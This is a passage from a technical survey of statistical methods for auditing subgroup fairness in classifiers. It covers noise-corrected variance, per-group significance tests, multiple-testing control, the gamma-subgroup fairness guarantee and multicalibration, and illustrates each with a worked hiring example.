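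The subtraction can produce a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero. This is sensible for a single report, but it brings back some upward bias, because a tool that performs equally well for every group can then score above zero but never below it. The correction also fails for the smallest groups. A group of one person has an observed rate of 0 or 1, so its estimated sampling variance is zero and the correction subtracts nothing for it, even though its rate is the noisiest in the data. In the Adult income data, many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

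### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Auditors often use the bootstrap to put an interval around a score. They resample each group's records separately with replacement, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

Lum and colleagues found that such intervals can miss the truth almost every time, even if the auditor corrects the variance in each new sample. The observed rate Y already differs from the true rate μ by chance. Each bootstrap sample treats Y as the truth and adds a second round of chance, so the variance of its rate Y* is nearly double:

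$$\mathrm{Var}(Y^*)=\frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n}-\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n^2}.$$

The usual correction removes only about half of this. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the whole amount, with Y* in place of μ, averaged over the groups.

They tested it on simulated data with 100 groups and about 5,000 people. In half of the scenarios every group had a true rate of 0.8, and in the other half the true rates ran from 0.1 to 0.9. The table gives the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true variance, over 1,000 simulations.

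| Scenario | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, 50 people per group | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Equal rates, 10 to 90 per group | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Unequal rates, 50 per group | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal rates, 10 to 90 per group | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

They then trained a classifier on 70% of the 48,842 records in the Adult data and tested it on the rest, where it was 87.3% accurate. American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9% of the test set, or about 130 people, and the oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1%, or about 15. The true positive rate counts only the high earners among them. For that base measure, the uncorrected 95% intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, which would normally be read as strong evidence of a disparity, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both.

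An uncorrected variance is zero only if all the observed rates are identical, so its bootstrap interval will lie above zero for almost any data. The double-corrected result is more informative than the uncorrected one, but it shows only that the data are compatible with equal rates.

### Testing one group at a time

A corrected variance doesn't show which groups the tool treats differently. Ferrara and colleagues test each group separately, by asking whether its complement gap could be due to chance. For large groups they use a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error. The squared standard error is

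$$\frac{r_g(1-r_g)}{n_g}+\frac{r_{\text{rest}}(1-r_{\text{rest}})}{n_{\text{rest}}},$$

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the gap. If the interval excludes zero, the test reports a violation.

The Wald test is unreliable when a group's observed rate is close to 0 or 1, because the first term is then close to zero. In one test set from the Adult data, two girls under 18 were in the "Other" race category, and the model predicted a high income for neither. The Wald interval for their gap ran from −0.204 to −0.192, a width of 1.2 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a group of two. The ordinary bootstrap gave the same interval.

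For small groups, Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian test. It starts from a flat prior, which treats every combination of rates as equally likely, and updates it with the observed counts. A computer then draws many plausible values of the gap, and the middle 95% form the interval. For the two girls, the interval ran from −0.190 to 0.488. The flat prior acts like one extra selection and one extra rejection in the group, so two rejections out of two become an estimated rate of 1/4, which is higher than everyone else's rate. This is an odd estimate for a group with no selections, but the interval is wide. Priors based on the training data gave narrower intervals for the girls, all of which included zero or had it as an endpoint.

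The method uses the Wald test only if there are at least 30 selections and 30 rejections both inside the group and outside it. The exact cutoff matters little. Across 20 random splits of the Adult data, a cutoff of 1 produced 1,159 violations, a cutoff of 10 produced 1,098 and a cutoff of 30 produced 1,097.

In the hiring example, groups A, B and C qualify for the Wald test (C only just, with 30 selections), and D needs the Bayesian one. A negative gap means the tool selects the group less often than everyone else. The next part of this section explains the score in the last column.

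| Group | Complement gap | 95% interval | Significant excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.163 | 0.101 to 0.224 | 0.101 |
| B | −0.047 | −0.117 to 0.024 | 0 |
| C | −0.150 | −0.246 to −0.054 | 0.054 |
| D | −0.353 | −0.42 to −0.23 | 0.23 |

Some groups are too small for any result to count as a violation. If a tool rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members before the test can find that the tool disadvantages it, even if the tool rejects every one of them. At a 90% rejection rate, the chance of 35 rejections in a row is $0.9^{35}$, or 2.5%, which is the share that a 95% interval leaves out at each end. If the tool rejects half of all applicants, the test can find a disadvantage in a group of ten, but only if the tool rejects at least nine of them.

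Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap, using COMPAS and Adult. The fixed limit flagged some small groups whose intervals included zero. It flagged one small COMPAS group in about half of the random splits, while the test gave the same result in all of them. In large groups, the fixed limit also missed gaps below 0.1 that were significant under the test.

They also plotted the size-weighted gaps of Kearns and colleagues and found that no single threshold separates "true violations" from the rest. But they used their own test to decide which violations were true, so the plot shows that the two criteria disagree but not which is better.

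### Counting only the excess over noise

A test gives a yes or no for each group, which is awkward for ranking models. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* turns the same intervals into a score. A group's *significant excess* is the distance from zero to the nearest end of its interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The model's score is the plain average of the significant excess over all groups. In the hiring example, this score is about 0.10, compared with 0.178 for the plain average of the complement gaps.

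The score removes nearly all of the noise. For a large group with no true gap, the observed gap averages 0.80 standard errors, while the significant excess averages only 0.02. But the score also understates real gaps, and by more when there is less data. If 4,000 people had applied, with the same group shares and selection rates, the score would have been about 0.14 instead of 0.10. The score can therefore rank models on the same test data, but a company that audits a smaller sample will tend to get a better result.

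SAFER, the training method from the same paper, penalises a smoothed version of this score. Yes-or-no decisions jump as a model's parameters change, so SAFER replaces each one with a curve that rises steeply near the decision threshold. For each subgroup, it computes a likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much better two separate rates fit the data than one shared rate. It uses this statistic to derive a noise threshold, and the main penalty applies almost entirely to gaps above that threshold. The algorithm holds the noise threshold fixed during each update so that it can't lower the penalty by making the estimate noisier instead of shrinking the gap. A small extra penalty applies to every subgroup, regardless of the evidence for a gap.

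The main experiments used true positive rates on five datasets. For each method, the paper reported the lowest log loss among the settings that cut the mean significant excess by at least half compared with ordinary training. Log loss measures the error in predicted probabilities, so lower is better. A model that predicts 0.5 for everybody gets 0.693.

| Dataset | SAFER | Penalty on squared gaps | Better of two FAIRRET penalties |
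|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 | 0.427 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 | 0.637 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 | 0.541 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.448 | 0.453 | 0.462 |
| ACS Coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 | 0.524 |

FAIRRET is a library of fairness penalties that, like the squared-gap penalty, ignore sampling noise. SAFER came first on every dataset, though on German Credit its lead over the squared-gap penalty was smaller than the standard error. Three older methods mostly failed to halve the score at all. (The COMPAS entry for squared gaps does not quite qualify either. Its excess is 0.0661 and the limit was 0.0646, so a setting that met the limit might have shown a larger lead for SAFER.)

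The comparison favors SAFER because SAFER is trained to improve the same score used to compare the methods. An experiment on artificial data gives better evidence because its results also include the raw gaps. The data had a gap of 0.15 built into some groups, including twelve with only about six qualified people each in the training data. For these twelve, the squared-gap penalty reduced the average raw gap by 0.090 on the training data but by only 0.037 on new data, so much of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise. At a similar log loss, SAFER reduced the average raw gap by 0.098 on the training data and 0.071 on new data.

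The noise threshold seems to matter most when there is little real disparity. On German Credit, ordinary training produced an average of 0.3 significant violations among 31 subgroups. As the penalty grew, SAFER's log loss stayed at 0.53 with the threshold, but without it rose from 0.53 to 0.69, which is no better than predicting 0.5 for everybody. Removing the threshold made no difference on COMPAS and did harm on Adult only when the penalty was strong.

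### Testing against a tolerance

With enough data, a test against zero flags differences too small to matter. If a million people applied in the same proportions, a gap of 0.002 between A and everyone else would be statistically significant. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, instead test whether the gap exceeds a tolerance the auditor sets in advance. They calculate a lower bound for the gap, which leads to one of three findings: the gap exceeds the tolerance, there is a gap but it may be within the tolerance, or the data don't establish a gap.

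Applying ordinary one-sided 95% bounds instead of their method, with a tolerance of 0.10, gives a different finding for each of the three disadvantaged groups in the hiring example. D's lower bound is about 0.28, well above the tolerance. C's is 0.07, so C has a real gap that may or may not be acceptable. B's is zero, so B may have no gap.

Tang and colleagues distinguish certifying a violation, where a false accusation does serious harm, from early screening, where missing a problem is worse. For certification, the chance of a false finding is at most about 5% when the true gap equals the tolerance. For smaller gaps, that chance shrinks toward zero as the data grow. For screening, they offer more sensitive tests, which raise more false alarms when the true gap is near the tolerance.

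### Testing many groups at once

A 5% error rate applies to each test separately. If a tool is perfectly even and an auditor runs 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false violation is 51%. With 91 pairs, the auditor should expect four or five false violations.

The strictest remedy controls the chance of wrongly flagging even one gap. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each of 91 tests would need a p-value below 0.00055. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true gap is zero. C's complement gap has a p-value of 0.002, so it passes with four tests but would fail with 91.

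Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, consider this strictness necessary for certifying that a model performs acceptably, but not for flagging problems, because a false flag does less harm than a false certificate. For flags, they control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. In one example they set this rate at 10%, so about nine in ten flagged groups should have a false positive rate at least five percentage points above average.

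The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also uses. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with $iq/m$, where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. The auditor then flags the group with the last p-value that is within its limit, and every group before it. For the four hiring groups and q = 0.05, the limits are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the auditor flags A, C and D but not B, which has a p-value of 0.19. The paper proves that its version controls the rate for groups that don't overlap. An audit of women, Black applicants and Black women together needs a separate justification because these groups overlap.

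Not every audit method includes such a correction. The algorithm of Ferrara and colleagues compares each p-value directly with 0.05. The missing correction can't explain most of their violations on the Adult dataset, because 20 splits and 89 groups give at most 1,780 tests, and chance would produce about 89 violations, far fewer than the 1,097 reported. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses Benjamini–Hochberg to count violations but not to calculate significant excess, so a tool that treats many groups equally will usually still score slightly above zero. Auditors who search thousands of subgroups need guarantees that hold for all of them at once, and these depend on the sample size and the complexity of the family of subgroups.

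### What this costs small groups

Leaving out small groups is the simplest way to reduce noise, but it can change a score greatly. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* reports a COMPAS model with an error-rate gap of 1.000, the largest possible. Removing groups with fewer than 30 test records reduced the gap to 0.296. Those groups contained 8 of the 1,235 people in the test set. A score that depends on eight people is useless for comparing models, but the new score doesn't measure how the model treats them. Lum and colleagues warn that excluding small groups may further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

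Shrinkage keeps small groups in the score but moves their rates toward the average. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use it in a measure of how stable a model's explanations are across subgroups. For a group of n people, the adjusted value gives weight n/(n+λ) to the group's own value and the remaining weight to the overall mean. They treat λ as a setting, but an auditor can also estimate it by dividing r(1−r) by the corrected variance between groups. In the hiring example, λ is 0.2458/0.0278, or about 9, which moves D's rate from 0.10 to 0.15 and hardly changes A's. Shrinkage relies on the assumption that a small group resembles everyone else unless there is enough data to indicate otherwise. This is reasonable for most groups but a bad guess for a group that faces unusual treatment.

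Size weights, minimum sizes and significance tests all make small groups count for less, but more data affects them differently. With more applicants in the same proportions, a test could detect smaller gaps and group D would exceed any reasonable minimum size, but D's size weight would not change. A test is therefore better than a size weight for handling noise alone.

*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* adds that size weights can discourage data collection. In its example, a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If collecting more records raises the group's share to 20%, the weighted gap rises to 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014), although the model is no worse. An auditor can avoid this problem by weighting by the group's share of the real population instead of its share of the dataset,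 since collecting more records doesn't change the population share.

A more basic weakness of tests is that a non-significant result is not evidence of equal treatment. B's interval runs from −0.117 to 0.024, so the data are compatible with both equal treatment and a shortfall of more than 11 percentage points. In the artificial data from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, a planted gap of 0.15 was significant in about 9% of cases with five qualified people per group, 52% with 30 and 95% with 120. For a group of 50 in the hiring example, the true shortfall would have to be about 0.18 for an audit to detect it 80% of the time.

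*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* treats sampling noise as a question of burden of proof. Its "optimist" assumes that a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and its "pessimist" assumes that it is unfair until the data show otherwise. Suppose a model must be at least 70% accurate for every group, and a group has 50 members. The optimist rejects the model if it gets 29 or fewer of them right, and the pessimist accepts it only if it gets 40 or more right. A model that gets 30 to 39 right passes the optimist's test but fails the pessimist's. The pessimist's test suits a developer who wants to claim that a tool is fair, and it gives the developer a reason to collect more data. The optimist's test suits someone who wants to show that a tool is unfair, but a company that uses it for its own audit benefits from having few records.

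*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a group as unresolved if its result is not significant, and reporting its raw gap, interval, size and the smallest gap the audit could have detected. The auditor can then collect more data or pool the group with similar ones. If the group is too small for either to help, the paper suggests looking for evidence in the decision process, such as which features the tool uses and how they relate to the protected attribute.

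## What the subgroup fairness guarantee of Kearns and colleagues requires

Kearns and colleagues introduce fairness gerrymandering with an example. A population is half black and half white, and half men and half women, with race and sex independent of each other. A classifier accepts every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else. It accepts 50% of each race and 50% of each sex, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately finds no gap, even though the classifier accepts all of the black men and none of the black women. If half the people in each of the four combinations of race and sex deserve acceptance, the false positive rates are also 50% for each race and each sex, and either 0% or 100% for each combination.

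Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, give a less extreme example in which two of the four combinations have a rate of 75% and the other two have a rate of 25%. The rate is still exactly 50% for every group defined by a single attribute.

### The family of subgroups and the condition

Checking the four combinations would reveal this classifier's unequal rates, but an auditor can't demand equal rates for every conceivable set of people. In the hiring example, the 435 selected applicants are a set with a selection rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier could be accused of unfairness to the people it misclassified.

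The auditor therefore chooses a family of subgroups, written $\mathcal G$, before looking at the decisions. Each subgroup is defined by a rule that uses only protected attributes. One natural family contains every combination of attribute values, such as "women", "women over 60" and "black women over 60". Another uses linear threshold functions, which give each person points for each protected attribute and include everyone whose total passes a cutoff. That family is infinite because the points and the cutoff can take any value.

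For selection rates, the tool satisfies gamma-subgroup fairness if

$$p_g\,\lvert r_g-r\rvert\;\le\;\gamma\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G,$$

where $p_g$ is the subgroup's prevalence, $r_g$ its selection rate and $r$ the overall rate. For false positive rates the condition is

$$P(g,\,Y=0)\,\lvert \mathrm{FPR}_g-\mathrm{FPR}\rvert\;\le\;\gamma\qquad\text{for every } g\in\mathcal G,$$

where the weight is the share of the whole population that belongs to the subgroup and did not deserve selection.

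In the gerrymandering example, each combination of race and sex has a weighted gap of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in selection rates and 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625 in false positive rates. If the family contained only the two races and the two sexes, both figures would be zero. The guarantee therefore depends on which subgroups the family contains, and a statement that a tool is "0.01-subgroup fair" means little without a description of them.

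A tool that selects everybody, or nobody, satisfies the condition for every family of subgroups, even at γ = 0. Kearns and colleagues rely on this in their training method because it guarantees that at least one fair classifier exists. It also means the condition limits only how unevenly a tool treats subgroups.

### The weighted gap is a covariance

The product of prevalence and gap has a simple meaning. Let G = 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else, and let Ŷ = 1 for people the tool selects. The covariance of G and Ŷ is the share of people who are both members and selected, minus the share one would expect if membership and selection were unrelated:

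$$\mathrm{Cov}(G,\hat Y)=P(G=1,\hat Y=1)-P(G=1)\,P(\hat Y=1)=p_g r_g-p_g r=p_g\,(r_g-r).$$

Its absolute value is the weighted gap. In the hiring example, 300 of the 1,000 applicants are selected members of A. If selection were unrelated to membership, there would be 0.60 × 435 = 261 selected members of A. The excess is 39 per thousand, or 0.039. With a limit of γ = 0.01, no subgroup in the family may have more than ten selections above or below its proportionate share for every 1,000 applicants.

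A subgroup and its complement always get the same score, because replacing G with 1 − G only changes the sign of the covariance. Of the 400 applicants outside A, 135 were selected, which is 39 fewer than the proportionate number of 174. Their gap is larger than A's (0.0975 against 0.065), but their prevalence is smaller, and the two differences cancel.

In covariance form, the score equals $p_g(1-p_g)$ times the complement gap, so it can't exceed 0.25, and every classifier meets the guarantee when γ is 0.25 or more. When subgroups don't overlap, their signed covariances add up to the covariance of the combined group. B, C and D have values of −0.00875, −0.0135 and −0.01675, and the three groups together have −0.039.

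Because weighted gaps can add up, a limit on each small subgroup doesn't carry over to the larger groups they form. Suppose C and D were younger and older women. With γ = 0.02, both would pass, but women as a whole would have a weighted gap of 0.030 and fail. Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *COVAriance-Induced Fairness Gap Penalty for Subgroup-Fair Clustering* and address the problem by including the single-attribute groups in the family alongside the combinations.

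Lee and colleagues study clustering, in which an algorithm sorts records into several clusters rather than accepting or rejecting them. They add up a subgroup's gaps over all the clusters, multiply the sum by the subgroup's prevalence, and prove that the largest result equals a maximum covariance. With two clusters, their score is twice that of Kearns and colleagues, because a subgroup that is overrepresented in one cluster is equally underrepresented in the other. A threshold on the Kearns score is therefore equivalent to one twice as large on theirs.

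### What a given γ allows

Dividing γ by a subgroup's prevalence gives the largest gap the condition allows. The table uses γ = 0.01.

| Share of population | Gap allowed | Group in the hiring example | Its gap | Its weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.017 | A | 0.065 | 0.039 |
| 25% | 0.04 | B | 0.035 | 0.00875 |
| 10% | 0.10 | C | 0.135 | 0.0135 |
| 5% | 0.20 | D | 0.335 | 0.01675 |
| 1% | any | – | – | – |

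Only B passes. If the company raised γ to 0.02, only A would fail. A is the group the tool treats best, but the condition counts an advantage the same as a disadvantage. With A in the family, the tool passes only if γ is at least 0.039.

In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tried values of γ from 0 to 0.03 on false positive rates in four datasets. Applied to selection rates, a γ of 0.03 would allow a gap of 0.60 for a group with 5% of the population. The smallest dataset had 396 students, so a γ of 0.01 there amounts to about four false positives.

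The table leaves out how selective the tool is, which matters a great deal in hiring. If the tool rejects every member of a subgroup, the gap equals the overall selection rate r and the weighted gap is $p_g r$. With an overall rate of 0.435 and γ = 0.01, the tool can reject everyone in a group that makes up as much as 2.3% of applicants and still pass. If it selects only 5% of applicants, that limit rises to 20%. If it selects 1%, it could reject every woman in a pool that is half women and still pass, with a weighted gap of 0.005.

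So γ has to be small compared with the overall selection rate, r. One way to ensure this is to divide the weighted gap by r, which gives the difference between the group's share of the selections and its share of the applicants. Group A has 69% of the selections and 60% of the applicants, a difference of nine percentage points. Similarly, when the overall false positive rate is low, the γ used for false positives has to be small compared with that rate.

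### Two restatements that change the guarantee

The guarantee limits the largest weighted gap, which is 0.039 in the hiring example. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos instead list the weighted mean, which is 0.078. With γ = 0.05, the tool would satisfy the original condition but fail their restated one.

When each person belongs to exactly one group, the weighted mean is at least twice the largest weighted gap, because the signed weighted gaps add up to zero. In the hiring example it is exactly twice as large. Molina and Loiseau state that the largest weighted gap is at most the weighted mean, which is at most the largest unweighted gap. In the example, these three scores are 0.039, 0.078 and 0.335.

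When Ferrara and colleagues restate the condition with complement gaps, A's weighted gap rises to 0.60 × 0.1625 = 0.0975. The restated condition also loses the symmetry, since the weighted gap for applicants outside A is only 0.40 × 0.1625 = 0.065.

The change distorts the score most when a group includes nearly everybody. Suppose a tool selects all 990 members of one group and rejects the ten people outside it. The original score is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, which passes at γ = 0.01. The restated score is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The restated score, which one might prefer, depends entirely on how the tool treats ten people. Kearns and colleagues chose their definition so that an auditor could ignore a group when either it or its complement is that small.

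### Why the gap is multiplied by prevalence

Kearns and colleagues weight each subgroup's gap by the subgroup's size so that an auditor can use a sample to estimate the gaps in the population for every subgroup in the family at once. They show that, with this weighting, a moderate amount of data is enough.

A subgroup's selection rate is an average over its own members, so with 50 members it is a rough estimate however large the rest of the sample is. The covariance is computed from shares of the entire sample, so in a sample of $m$ people the error in each share is at most of order $1/\sqrt m$, whether the subgroup has 50 members or 600.

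The next step is to cover many subgroups together. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, says that a share estimated from m people is wrong by more than ε with probability at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. With N subgroups, the chance that any of the N shares is that far off is at most N times as large. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

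With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, estimating the share of people who are both in a given subgroup and selected requires about 32,000 people for fourteen subgroups and about 88,000 for a million. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, so for d yes-or-no attributes, which define $2^d$ full combinations, it grows linearly with d.

An infinite family has no value of N, so it needs a different measure, the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of people from which the family can pick out every possible subset. The family "everyone older than t", for every age t, can include or exclude any one person, but it can't include a 30-year-old without also including a 50-year-old, so its VC dimension is 1. The family of age bands, "between s and t", can pick out any subset of two people with different ages, but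 it can't pick out the youngest and oldest of three people without the one in the middle, so its VC dimension is 2. Linear threshold functions on d numerical attributes have a VC dimension of d + 1.

A family with a small VC dimension may be infinite, but it can't divide up a finite sample in very many ways. Age cutoffs split m people into at most m + 1 different sets. In general, a result called Sauer's lemma limits the number of sets to roughly $m^d$ for a VC dimension of d. That number takes the place of N, and its logarithm is only $d\ln m$. This leads to the theorem that Kearns and colleagues prove: with probability at least 1 − δ, every weighted gap in the sample is within about

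$$\sqrt{\frac{\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal G)\big)\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

of its value in the population, up to constants and further logarithmic factors. $\mathcal H$ is the set of classifiers the developer could have chosen. It appears because a developer may train and audit on the same data. For an audit of one finished tool on new data, only the family of subgroups counts.

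If the family contained every possible set of people, its VC dimension would be infinite and the theorem would give no guarantee. This is the formal counterpart of the complaint that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. The theorem covers only how much data is needed, but finding the worst subgroup in a large family is computationally hard even with plenty of data.

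These bounds are cautious, but even by a more realistic estimate, the hiring example is too small for γ = 0.01. If the tool had no true gap between groups, A's measured weighted gap in a sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of about 0.008 and would exceed 0.01 about one time in five.

Without the weight, the error depends on the size of the smallest subgroup. In *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) compare each set of people with its complement without weighting the result. They prove that the error of the largest difference is roughly $\sqrt{\ln(N)/n_{\min}}$, where $N$ is the number of sets and $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest set or complement. In the hiring example, $n_{\min}$ is 50 rather than 1,000, so the error is about 4.5 times as large. Kim, Lee and colleagues therefore leave out sets below a minimum size.

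*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) puts these alternatives into one formula: the largest product of a group's weight and its gap. Ordinary group fairness gives a weight of 1 to a few named groups and 0 to all others. A minimum-size rule gives a weight of 1 to every group above the cutoff and 0 to those below it. Kearns and colleagues make the weight proportional to the group's size. With a cutoff of 5%, D would count in full, but one fewer applicant would remove it from the audit, whereas under the proportional weight the same loss would barely reduce D's weight.

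Lee and colleagues add a reason unrelated to sampling. A subgroup with one member has a selection rate of either 0 or 1, so if the overall rate is 0.435, the subgroup's gap is at least 0.435 whether or not the tool selects that person. Only a tool that selects almost everybody or almost nobody could meet an unweighted limit on the gaps of such subgroups.

### When there are many small groups

Critics of the weight, including Gohar and Cheng, object that it leaves small subgroups unprotected. Molina and Loiseau share that concern and also show that the score can fail to reflect unfairness to nearly the whole population. Their example has 991 groups that don't overlap. One contains 1% of the population, and the other 990 contain 0.1% each.

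In the first scenario, the tool selects everyone in the 1% group and half of the people in every other group. The overall selection rate is 0.505. The 1% group has a gap of 0.495 and a weighted gap of 0.00495, and the other groups have gaps of 0.005. In the second scenario, the tool selects everyone in the 1% group and in 495 of the small groups, and nobody in the other 495. The overall rate is still 0.505, but the gap for 99% of the population rises about a hundredfold, to roughly 0.5. The maximum weighted gap is still 0.00495, because the small groups' weighted gaps are only about 0.0005.

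Molina and Loiseau propose limiting the share of people who face a large disparity. A tool is "(ε, δ)-probably intersectionally fair" if the disparity exceeds ε with probability at most δ. Their main version draws a decision at random, then draws two groups in proportion to how often each receives that decision. The disparity is the logarithm of the ratio of the two groups' rates. A simpler version draws one person and compares that person's group with the whole population. Under the simpler version, if 10,000 people apply and δ is 0.01, the expected number of people whose group has a disparity above ε is at most 100.

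With δ = 0.01, the smallest ε that works in the example rises from 0.005 in the first scenario to 0.505 in the second, so this measure does register the change. (The paper prints 0.99 in place of δ, apparently meaning the share of people within the limit.)

This measure can also ignore some people, but its user sets the maximum share, δ. In the hiring example, δ = 0.05 lets the auditor disregard exactly D's 50 applicants, so ε is 0.135, which is C's gap. With δ = 0.04, D counts and ε rises to 0.335. Molina and Loiseau deliberately accept some omissions, arguing that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand is fair to an extent and that it may be possible to compensate that person directly.

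The probabilistic measure also loses the statistical advantage of weighting by group size, because the auditor again needs to know the rate in each small group. Even in 2,458,285 US census records, Molina and Loiseau found that some combinations of protected attributes lacked one of the two predicted outcomes, and they had to work with eight attributes at a time. They derived upper limits on ε from single-attribute rates and measures of dependence between the attributes, but described these limits as not very effective.

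A defender of Kearns and colleagues could reply that the family in the example contains too few subgroups. In the second scenario, the 495 fully selected small groups together make up 49.5% of the population. Their union, which the family leaves out, has a weighted gap of 0.495 × 0.495 = 0.245, close to the maximum of 0.25. Kearns and colleagues work with general classes of subgroups, instead of a list of small ones, so that the family will include sets like this union.

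The reply works only if the family contains the right union, or one that overlaps heavily with it. An extension of the original gerrymandering example shows this. Suppose there are six independent yes-or-no attributes, each held by half the population, and a tool accepts only people who have an odd number of them. It accepts everybody in 32 of the 64 full combinations and nobody in the other 32. Every group defined by five or fewer attributes has an acceptance rate of exactly 50%, and each full combination has a weighted gap of 1/64 × 0.5 = 0.0078. The tool therefore satisfies γ = 0.01 for every combination of attributes, full or partial, even though the acceptance rate of each full combination is as far as possible from the overall rate of 50%.

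The tool's disparity does show up in subgroups defined by linear threshold functions. One such subgroup is people with at least three of the six attributes, who cover 42 of the 64 possible attribute combinations and make up 42/64 of the population. The tool accepts 26 of those 42 combinations, so the subgroup's weighted gap is 0.078.

An auditor could also include every union of the small groups. The worst union would consist of all the groups above the overall rate (or all those below it), and its weighted gap would be exactly half of the prevalence-weighted mean. In the second scenario, the mean is 0.50 and the worst union scores 0.25. So the weighted mean that Krasanakis and Papadopoulos list is, apart from a factor of two, the right score for this family of unions. However, the family's VC dimension equals the number of groups, 991 here, so the data needed for a given precision grow roughly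 in proportion to the number of groups rather than to its logarithm.

In practice, the auditor has to choose which unions to check. Kim and colleagues let the auditor list them: every full combination that is large enough, every single-attribute group, and any others the auditor chooses, such as pairs of attributes. This would not catch the six-attribute tool, but it ensures that a disparity for women as a whole, or for black applicants as a whole, isn't missed because the combinations within those groups are small.

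### Multicalibration

Gamma-subgroup fairness applies to yes-or-no decisions. Many tools instead give each person a probability, such as a 70% chance of repaying a loan. Such a tool is *calibrated* if about 70% of the people to whom it gives 70% do repay, and likewise for every other value. It is *multicalibrated* if this also holds within every subgroup in a large family. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), independently of Kearns and colleagues, who describe it as the calibration counterpart of their own definitions.

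A tool that gives everyone their true probability is multicalibrated for any family of groups, but it will usually violate statistical parity, because true probabilities differ between groups. So multicalibration doesn't penalise accuracy, but it also doesn't stop a company from selecting 50% of A and 10% of D if the scores behind those decisions are right for both groups. Group size matters for multicalibration too. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large subsets, and that it need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the subsets.

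Violations of multicalibration are harder to reduce to one number, since each subgroup has an error at every predicted value. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) adds up the absolute errors over the predicted values and takes the largest total. For yes-or-no membership, the score is

$$\max_{g\in\mathcal G}\;\sum_v\Big\lvert\,\mathbb E\big[\,g(X)\,\mathbf 1\{f(X)=v\}\,(v-Y)\,\big]\Big\rvert ,$$

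where f(X) is the prediction, v runs over its possible values, and g(X) is 1 for members and 0 for others. Suppose a group has 5% of the population. Half its members get a prediction of 0.4 when their true rate is 0.5, and half get 0.8 when their true rate is 0.6. The group's error is 0.025 × 0.1 + 0.025 × 0.2 = 0.0075. Since the average runs over the whole population, a group's error counts in proportion to its prevalence, just as in gamma-subgroup fairness.

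The paper also defines a stricter "swap" version, which picks the worst group separately for each predicted value and then adds up the results. The paper's weights run from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which can change the result by up to a factor of three. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the sum to predictions of several quantities at once, and notes that other researchers use a different error measure for a related problem. Two published multicalibration errors are therefore comparable only if they use the same formula.

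Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, argue for a different weight. For each subgroup, they find the range of predicted values over which the errors add up to the largest total and divide that total by the subgroup's size. They then divide by the noise expected if the predictions were perfectly calibrated, rescale so that the whole population has a weight of 1, and report the largest result. *MCGrad* (2025), a method for multicalibrating models at web scale, uses the same score.

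Because noise shrinks with the square root of the number of people, a subgroup's weight in this score is roughly the square root of its prevalence. D's weight would be about 0.22 instead of 0.05. With square-root weights, the weighted selection-rate gaps in the hiring example are 0.050 for A, 0.018 for B, 0.043 for C and 0.075 for D, so D replaces A as the group with the largest weighted gap. Guy and colleagues found that the score became mostly noise when they left the weight out, which supports Kearns and colleagues' view that small subgroups have to count for less. But it also suggests that a weight proportional to prevalence discounts them more than sampling noise requires.

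## How to search for the worst subgroup when there are too many to list

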